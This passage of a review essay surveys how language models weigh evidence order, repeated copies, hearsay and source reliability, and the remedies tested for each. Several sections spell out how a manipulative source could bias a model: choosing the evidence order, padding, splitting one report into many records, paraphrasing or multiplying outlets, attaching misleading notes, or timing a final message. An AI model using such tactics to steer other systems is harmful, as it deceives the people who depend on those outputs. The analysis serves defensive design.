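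Other tasks showed that a larger model can be more accurate in one belief without being more accurate in another that depends on it. In a film-recommendation task, the model had to infer which of four types a user belonged to and then predict a rating. On a scale where 0 matches the Bayesian answer exactly and 100 is the worst possible, the error about the user's type fell from 61 in the smallest Llama model to 45 in the largest, while the error about the rating rose from 28 to 53. Some error was unavoidable, because the Bayesian calculation used full rating distributions and the models received only averages, but that doesn't explain why the largest model predicted ratings less accurately than the smallest.

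Taking part in the conversation also changed the models' beliefs. In one task, models read accounts of social conflicts and judged whether the narrator was at fault. They gave a lower probability of fault when they were talking to the narrator than when they received the same facts passively. The bias was strongest at first, and it shrank in the larger models as more evidence arrived. In a medical task with patients who described their symptoms accurately, conversation lowered the final probability that five of the seven models gave to the correct urgency level, by 0.05 to 0.17.

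Written reasoning can help models update on a series of evidence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models choose a series of experiments and update on the results. All the models diverged from the Bayesian answer after a few experiments, but the performance gap narrowed considerably when they could reason first. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B matched the performance of the Bayesian benchmark throughout.

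### A benchmark that ignores order

Lei and Cooper compared language models with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve through observed points and calculates how uncertain the fit is everywhere else. With fixed settings, a Gaussian process gives the same result whatever order the points arrive in. Lei and Cooper showed a language model the same points with the most informative first, with the least informative first, or in random order. After each point, they recorded the model's accuracy and its confidence, measured by token probability.

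The language models' confidence fell at first and later recovered. It reached its low point earlier when the informative points came first than when they came last. When they came last, the models stayed confident for longer while barely changing their predictions. Even with all the points available, the models could give different results depending on the order of the points.

Lei and Cooper take both the dip and the order dependence as signs that the model is doing something other than narrowing down the possible curves. The order dependence is better evidence for this than the dip. A Bayesian who is nearly sure that a curve is a straight line can reasonably become less confident after seeing a point far from the line. A Gaussian process with fixed settings never does this, because its uncertainty depends only on where the points are and not on their values. But neither should reach different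 final beliefs when the same points arrive in a different order. The study did not ask models to reason in writing, so its results concern their immediate answers.

### Whether the first or the last item wins

Several experiments found the opposite pattern, in which early evidence counts for more. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models balanced sets of documents for and against a claim. The models kept their prior belief more often when the supportive documents came first. Written reasoning changed their beliefs little, and seemed mostly to rationalise the belief the documents had already produced.

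*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolates the effect of position more cleanly by placing the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral text in a fixed order in the other places. In four models, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, the evidence moved the belief further when it came first. Written reasoning reduced this bias in Qwen3 by an amount equivalent to about 12% in the odds. The design avoids the problem of position in the criminal cases, but it doesn't test how order matters when pieces of evidence conflict.

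Even within one experiment, it isn't always clear whether models give more weight to early or late evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judge a defendant over several rounds. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, even if the prompt told the model to update as a Bayesian. The paper calls this a bias towards early evidence, but the fall looks at least as much like a bias towards the latest item.

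Two further papers report that order matters in other settings. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), models played doctors, and the diagnostic beliefs of the model playing a paediatrician depended on which specialist it had consulted first. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) finds that paraphrasing the prompt barely changes a model's measured uncertainty, but reordering the evidence does change it.

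No single account explains all these results. The experiments differ in which models they test, how long the prompts are, how they measure beliefs, and whether the evidence conflicts with something the model already believed. A designer who knows that one model favours late evidence in criminal cases can't assume that it also does so with retrieved documents. A manipulator would likewise have to test the target model on the specific task to learn whether evidence has more influence at the start or the end.

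### Models that ignore order

Training can remove at least some of the effect. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models fine-tuned to imitate a Bayesian assistant that recommends options to a user based on the user's earlier choices. The experimenters tested for order effects by shuffling the evidence within the first four rounds. The models matched the Bayesian recommendation equally well on the original and shuffled sequences, and the paper concludes that they are invariant to order. Equal average accuracy is slightly weaker than invariance, since a model could get some cases right in one order and different cases right in the other.

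*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) instead adds a term to the training objective that penalises the model for reaching different beliefs when the same evidence comes in a different order. This made the model more consistent, but somewhat worse in other respects.

General improvements in models may also reduce the order effect. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares five families of models and finds that larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem. The drop in the order effect from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 fits this trend, as does the low figure for Qwen3-32B. But size alone isn't enough, because the two largest Llama models in Kawada and Kellis's test had order effects among the highest of the nine models.

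### Drift without new evidence

A model's belief can also change in a predictable direction while it reasons, which violates the martingale condition. In 2024 Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes used that condition to test whether language models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would, and concluded that they don't. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns the condition into a measure of how models reason.

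They collected a model's belief at the start of a step of reasoning and at the end, for many questions, and fitted a line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If the starting belief doesn't predict the change, M is zero. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low, so reasoning reinforces the model's initial leaning. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

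They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an internet forum, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. When M is 0.103, two beliefs that start 0.5 apart move about 0.05 further apart in one step, and the effect can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Instructing the models to think critically made little difference. M averaged 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

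The result was weaker when two copies of a model debated each other. On forecasts, none of the 18 debate scores differed reliably from zero.

He and his colleagues had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and score the belief it expressed. The model's scores agreed well with two human evaluators' scores, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Random scoring errors could not have produced the positive slopes, because if the model accidentally scores a starting belief too high, the belief will tend to appear to fall afterwards, which makes the slope more negative.

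A more serious objection is that a positive score doesn't always mean bad reasoning. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims that turn out true 80% of the time and 0.4 to claims that turn out true 20% of the time. Good reasoning should then move the first group up and the second group down, which gives a positive slope. The martingale condition concerns the average update under the model's own probabilities, which are wrong if the model starts out too cautious. For forecasts, the accuracy data count against this explanation, because setups with scores further from zero had less accurate probabilities, whereas correcting excessive caution would have made them more accurate. He and colleagues didn't find the same link for decisions on papers, where the right answer is itself a noisy judgement.

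Entrenchment occurs when a model goes on thinking by itself, whereas Kawada and Kellis found that models give their earlier beliefs too little weight when an outside message proposes an answer. The two results therefore need not conflict. If both hold for the same model, a source could gain by sending the last message before the model starts to reason, because the message would override the earlier belief and the reasoning would then reinforce the new one. Neither paper tests this combination.

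### The order of training data

A language model's beliefs can depend on the order of its training data as well as the order of evidence in a prompt. A network learns through many small adjustments, each starting from where the last one ended, so the same training examples in a different order can produce a different network. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker could slow or prevent learning in image and text classifiers, or make them respond to a hidden trigger, by changing only the order of their training data. Later work on language models found broadly that recent training tends to have a stronger effect and that further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. This resembles the fading of old evidence within a prompt, but the mechanism is different, and a model that is insensitive to the order of a prompt may still have beliefs that depend on the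 order of its training.

### When a source chooses the order

Bessis and colleagues, Kawada and Kellis, and Lei and Cooper chose which orders to compare in their experiments. Their results therefore show what can happen by accident, for example when a search engine or a message queue happens to deliver documents in a particular order. But a source that wants a particular conclusion can look for the order that best supports it.

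Under Kawada and Kellis's law, if each later message has a greater weight, the source does best to start with the message most damaging to its claim and work up to the most favourable. Suppose four messages have strengths of 4 to 1 and 2 to 1 for a claim, and 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 against it. A Bayesian who starts at even odds ends at a probability of 0.5 in every order. A receiver with w = 0.5 ends at 0.8 in the best order for the source and 0.2 in the worst. The law also implies that a message with no force would pull the odds towards even, so a source could weaken an unwelcome belief by sending padding.

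Both predictions go beyond the data. The test of order used two messages, its effects were smaller than the law predicts, and every message proposed an answer. The difference of 0.60 points in GPT-5.2 is also an average over six cases and two fixed orders, so other orders could have larger effects. Ten documents have more than 3.6 million possible orders, and a source with its own copy of the model can try thousands of them before it sends anything.

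A receiver who knows that an interested party arranged the evidence can allow for it, as the judge in the prosecutor example allowed for hidden tests. A language model might do the same, but that is a separate question from whether order affects it when nobody has arranged the evidence. Designers can investigate both questions by running the search on their own system, first without any warning and then with a statement that one side chose the order.

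## How language models treat repeated and unreliable reports, and which remedies have been tested

To weigh a soft report correctly, a receiver needs to know how reliable the source is and how much the report depends on reports already counted. In experiments from 2026, language models could often identify both when asked, but many then gave them too little weight, or the wrong weight, when making a judgement. The best models combine dependent reports almost perfectly if the prompt states every relevant probability. Real reports seldom include those probabilities, so researchers have tested remedies such as instructions, filters, training and external software.

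### Recognising the better source and relying on it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in 13 models. In one test, two sources disagree about a fact. One was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it would support. They then swapped the two records. If nothing else distinguishes the reports, a Bayesian always sides with the source with the better record, so the swap should change every answer.

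| Model | Identified the better source | Change in answers after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |

Recognizing whether reports are independent is a separate skill. Qwen3.5-27B barely reacted when the records were swapped, but it distinguished copies from fresh evidence well. Repeating a report changed its answers by 2 percentage points, having a second speaker relay the same observation changed them by 6, and giving the second speaker a separate observation changed them by 59. The effect of independence also depends on the test. For GPT-6 Sol, it was 42 points in this comparison but less than 1 point in another that also varied reliability and the quality of the evidence.

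Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found the same gap in medicine, where one clinical trial often leads to several publications. In three groups of publications, GPT-5.5 identified the independent study in all ten attempts per group. When asked to weigh the evidence, it gave too much credit to a second report of the same trial in all five attempts per group. Telling it to group the reports by study reduced this error from four attempts in five to none in later cases. These small samples suggest that the model had the information but needed a prompt to use it.

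Prompts don't work equally well on every model. Zhang and colleagues restated each source's record next to the question, which raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 to 26 points. Organising the facts as a ledger added nothing, but adding a rule for weighing them raised the swap's effect to 64 points. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout. The restatement also cut the effect of text order in the 27B model from 42 points to 7. Irrelevant material of the same length cut it to 16, so much of that drop did not depend on the facts.

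### Hearsay

Wording alone can also indicate how reliable a report is. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The added sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The models estimated the statement's probability before and after seeing the added sentence.

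In GPT-6.1 Sol, sentences presented as fact moved the estimate by an average of 25.3 points in the expected direction, and anonymous hearsay moved it by 19.9. The corresponding shifts were 18.6 and 16.6 points in Qwen3-8B, and 20.0 and 15.2 in OLMo-2-7B. Hearsay therefore had roughly three quarters or more of the effect of stated fact in these three models. Across all 15 model set-ups, hearsay reliably had a smaller effect in 13, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. We can't tell whether the models gave hearsay too much weight, because the materials specify only the direction in which each sentence should move belief.

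In all three models, hearsay more often moved the estimate in the wrong direction, for example 22% of the time instead of 16% in OLMo-2-7B. This part of the result is harder to defend, because someone who merely doubts a speaker should adjust their estimate less, but still in the same direction. They should move it the other way only if they think the speaker's saying something makes it less likely to be true.

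In some models, the form of the question mattered more than the hearsay label. When Jhang asked Qwen3-8B for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average shift that facts produced fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points. A designer who calculates likelihood ratios from a model's stated probabilities would therefore get different ratios for the same sentence, depending on how the question was asked.

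### Copies, outlets and record boundaries

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a news version of Garber's repeated glimpses. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge the claims only from the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims. For the last column, the researchers included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

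| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false claims, so they weren't detecting lies. The relevant comparison is between one report and three copies of it, because the copies add no evidence. The difference is large in the two smaller models and statistically unreliable in the Gemini models. All four models are old by late 2026, so the figures may not describe current systems.

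Llama 3.2 appears to count outlets instead of texts, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies of a report came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to wording, and accepted every claim when three outlets phrased the report differently. To mislead these models, a source would need several outlet names for Llama and a paraphrasing tool for Gemini.

The note didn't make Gemini 2.5 Pro count the reports correctly either. Three reprints of one source deserve as much belief as a single report, which the model accepted 64% of the time. With the note, it never accepted the reprinted claim. It seems to have treated the note as a warning against the claim. If so, anyone who can attach such a note to a rival's reports could make the model disregard them.

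A system can give one text the weight of several reports by storing it in pieces. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words of evidence from one document to four small models as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, although the words and their order were the same. Merging evidence from four separate sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. A search tool that cuts long pages into passages therefore gives those pages extra weight, and a source can gain the same advantage by publishing one report as four pages.

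### Two sources, three reports each

Copied reports are the simplest case. Two reports from the same newsroom or laboratory are usually only partly dependent, so the second should still count, but less than a report from elsewhere. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test for this in which the right answer can be calculated exactly.

A hidden state is either 0 or 1, with a given prior probability. Each of two sources forms its own reading of the state and issues three reports. Each report repeats the source's reading but has some chance of flipping it. Any one report is right with probability 0.65. The researchers set the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, a source's reports err independently, and at 1 they always agree. The study used 744 cases at each level, for a total of 2,976,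 and the prompt included all the probabilities and the source of every report.

A single report favours its answer by 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.86 to 1. If errors are independent, three agreeing reports from one source favour it by 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1. With a correlation of 0.3, the source's reading is right with probability 0.749 and each report flips it with probability 0.199. Three agreeing reports then have a likelihood ratio of

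(0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³) / (0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³) ≈ 2.9

The next table applies this to a case where the prior is 0.5 and all six reports agree.

| Correlation within a source | Ratio from one source's three reports | Correct probability | If all six reports count as independent | If each source counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
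| 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

Counting each source once is correct if its reports are copies, but otherwise it gives them too little weight. Counting every report as separate evidence is correct only if the reports' errors are independent.

### Telling a model to count each source once

Shao and colleagues gave four models the same cases with and without an extra instruction. The instruction was to use only each source's earliest report, count it once, and treat it as correct with probability 0.65. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one across the cases.

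Without the instruction, at a correlation of 0, Claude Opus 5.5 answered within 0.001 of the correct probability in 743 of 744 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744. With the instruction, both models followed the rule just as precisely in every case, so they reproduced its error. Their average error rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.21 in the probability.

Part of this error comes from discarding agreement, as in the table. The rest comes from sources whose reports disagree. If two of a source's three reports are 1 and the third is 0, together they are exactly as strong evidence for 1 as a single report of 1, at any correlation below 1. A third of the time, the odd report arrives first and the rule counts the source as evidence for 0. Using each source's majority report instead of its first would cut the rule's error at a correlation of 0 from 0.045 to 0.019.

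Claude Haiku 5.5 lost accuracy when the reports were independent and gained it when they were highly dependent.

| Average squared error | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, followed exactly | 0.0441 | 0.0230 | 0.0123 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 without the instruction | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with the instruction | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |

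Without the rule, Haiku gave too much weight to sources whose reports agreed. At a correlation of 1, where three agreeing reports are worth one, it treated them as worth about 2.9. Its error without the rule grew with the correlation, while the rule's own error shrank to zero. Haiku mostly followed the rule when told to, so the instruction began to reduce its error at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

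GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the prior. At a correlation of 0, the instruction reduced its error by 0.014, even though its answer matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases. In nearly all of those 165, the rule returns the prior. The instruction seems to have helped by making the model use the reports at all. Checking whether a model obeys such an instruction is therefore a poor way to tell whether it helps. A designer with labelled cases can instead compare the model's accuracy with and without the instruction.

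A gentler note, which told the models to avoid both over-counting and under-counting, did almost no harm to any of the four. But it helped Haiku less than the strict rule did when dependence was high.

The near-perfect scores depend on what the prompt disclosed. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the correlation with a verbal description and withheld the related probabilities. Opus then came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had done so in all 998 before. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since no one could calculate the exact answer from the verbal description. The follow-up is still the more realistic test, because a news agency doesn't publish the correlation between its errors.

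The instruction stops a manipulative source from gaining influence by repeating itself under one name, but not under several. It also makes order matter again, because a source with two reports for a claim and one against can send a favourable one first, and a model following the instruction will ignore the other two. Taking the majority of each source's reports prevents this, though the source can still choose which reports to issue.

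### Filtering out copies beforehand

Another option is to remove copies before the model sees them, so that it doesn't have to judge which reports depend on each other. Metales and colleagues detected copies with software that compares overlapping runs of five words. In 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, it matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. They then inserted claims into real articles and showed the model only one report from each group of copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted from networks of copies fell from around 60% to 9%.

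This filter fails when reports are reworded. When three language models rewrote 200 articles, the software linked none of the rewrites to their originals. The researchers added a second test that checks how many of the names in a later report were missing from the earlier one. With both tests, phi4 accepted 14% of lies spread through rewrites, but 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. The name test recognised only 17% of the reports that real newsrooms had derived from a shared source. Filtering also reduced acceptance of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points in phi4 and by 10 in Llama 3.2.

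So a filter removes the kind of repetition that is easiest to produce and makes the next easiest kind somewhat harder. Coordinated sources that don't copy each other, like those in Levy and colleagues' model, still get past it. The filter also doesn't change how the language model responds to the order of the remaining reports.

### Training on report lineage

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* describes a way to train a model to use a report's lineage, the record of which earlier reports it came from. The training examples come in matched sets of four transcripts. The first contains an observation, the second adds reports that only relay it, the third adds a new observation instead, and the fourth adds the relays and then the new observation. A Bayesian would give the claim in question the same probability after the first transcript as after the second, and the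 same probability after the third as after the fourth, so the new observation shifts the log odds by the same amount whether or not relays came first.

Ordinary training compares each answer with a target. This method also penalises differences between answers within a set:

- adding only relayed reports should not change the answer
- new evidence should change it by the Bayesian amount, whatever relays came before
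- reversing the order of two new observations should not change it

The experimenters trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, and compared them with copies that had only ordinary training. After eight relays of one observation, the ordinary Qwen model's log odds had drifted by 1.01 on average, enough to move a probability of 0.5 to 0.73. The lineage-trained model's log odds had drifted by 0.09, enough to move it to 0.52. Errors in response to new evidence fell by 41% in Qwen and 44% in Phi. The model still reacted to new observations about as accurately as before, so it had not simply learned to ignore reports.

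The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the ordinary training gave targets for seven kinds of transcript, none of which contained relayed reports without new evidence. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing relays at all rather than from the penalties. The three main measures cover relays, new evidence and fit to the Bayesian answer, so they don't show how much the order penalty helped by itself.

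Lineage training reduces the effect of repetition even when each relay is reworded, which a text filter can't do. But the prompts truthfully state which report each relay came from. A source can still get the same evidence counted twice by omitting that link or describing a relay as a new observation. The more a model has learned to trust lineage records, the more a false one can mislead it.

### Training on a Bayesian's answers

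Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained the models described in the last section, which did equally well on shuffled evidence. In each of five rounds, a Bayesian assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then sees which flight the user chooses and updates its estimate of the user's preferences. The researchers trained one version of the model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and another on the user's choices.

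*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* compares training on a Bayesian assistant's recommendations with training on users' actual choices. Gemma-2 9B matched the assistant's recommendations 84% of the time when trained on them, and 69% when trained on users' choices, even though those training answers were always correct. The untrained model's rate was close to the one in three expected by chance.

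Training on imperfect Bayesian recommendations works better than training on the user's actual choices, probably because the recommendations depend only on evidence the model has been given, while the choices also depend on preferences that can't yet be inferred from it. Training on actual choices therefore rewards some lucky guesses and penalises some sensible ones.

The experimenters also estimated each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then calculated the best flight from those estimates. The results showed that the version trained on actual choices had more information about the user than it used in its recommendations, much like the models that could name the better source but didn't rely on it. The version trained on Bayesian answers did about as well as its beliefs allowed. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one made no reliable difference to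 either version's accuracy, but replacing three reduced it.

Given the shuffling result, the method removes most of what a source could gain on average by reordering the evidence in this task. It doesn't address repetition or shared sources, because all the evidence is one user's own choices, with no second-hand reports. A model can learn from a Bayesian teacher only the kinds of dependence that the teacher's calculations include, so those calculations would first have to account for copied and partly dependent reports.

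### Moving the arithmetic outside the model

The last remedy takes the updating away from the language model. In *MOBAYES* (Kesmen and colleagues, 2026), the model talks to a patient and turns each answer into a symptom, a value and a confidence label. A separate program stores and updates the probabilities of the diseases, chooses the next question and decides when to give a diagnosis.

The program enters hedged answers as virtual evidence. Each confidence label has a fixed weight c: 1 for a clear "yes" or "no", 0.8 for an answer that takes some interpretation, 0.5 for "I think so", and 0.25 or 0.05 for weaker signals. The imaginary event behind the answer has probability 1 if the symptom has the reported value and 1 − c if it doesn't. Averaging over both possibilities gives the likelihood of the answer under disease d:

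L(d) = c × P(reported value | d) + (1 − c)

The program then multiplies each disease's probability by L(d) and rescales.

Suppose two diseases are equally likely, and 90% of people with the first have a fever, compared with 20% of people with the second. If a patient answers a clear "yes" to fever, the probability of the first disease rises to 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.82. If the patient answers "I think so", the likelihoods are 0.95 and 0.6, and the probability rises only to about 0.61. An answer with weight c in effect favours fever over no fever by a ratio of 1 / (1 − c), which is 2 to 1 for "I think so", where c = 0.5. A clear answer has c = 1, so the program treats it as certain, however unreliable the patient is. The program uses the same weights for every patient and symptom, but a clinic with follow-up data could replace them with measured ones.

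In a test with 100 simulated patients and 49 possible diseases, MoBayes with the small model GPT-5.4-nano ranked the right diagnosis first 82% of the time. The best competing method, which used the same model but relied on it for the reasoning, did so 60% of the time. In a separate test with 50 patients, MoBayes scored 78%, compared with 60% for the much larger GPT-5.4 on its own.

Those results overstate the design's benefit, because the program took its probabilities from about a million records in the same synthetic dataset as the test patients. When the researchers had a large language model supply the probabilities instead, a small model with the program roughly matched the large model's accuracy on the cases each chose to diagnose, at about a tenth of the price per token. This supports separating language from arithmetic to save money and make the reasoning auditable, but it is weaker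 evidence that the separation improves diagnosis.

The program asks about each symptom once, so a patient who reports a fever five times is counted as reporting it once. However confident a patient sounds, an answer can't count for more than the symptom itself does in the program's tables. A patient can still lie, and can affect the weight of an answer by sounding sure, because the language model or a simple pattern match sets the label from the wording.

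The program still assumes that symptoms are independent given the disease, so it counts fever and chills as separate evidence even though they usually occur together. The researchers say that models that represent dependence between symptoms could replace this assumption, but would require more computation and estimates of many more probabilities.

The order of the answers doesn't change the result of multiplying them together, but it can change when the program stops. After a minimum number of questions, MoBayes gives a diagnosis as soon as one disease passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, two diseases start at even odds, and two answers favour the first disease by 4 to 1 and 3 to 1, while a third counts against it by 6 to 1. If the two favourable answers come first, the odds reach 12 to 1 and the program stops at a probability of 0.92. If the unfavourable answer comes first,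 the odds after all three are 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67, and the program keeps asking. A patient has little control over the order because the program picks the questions. In a system where sources choose when to report, a designer could prevent them from exploiting the order by fixing in advance which evidence the system must collect before it compares the result with the threshold.
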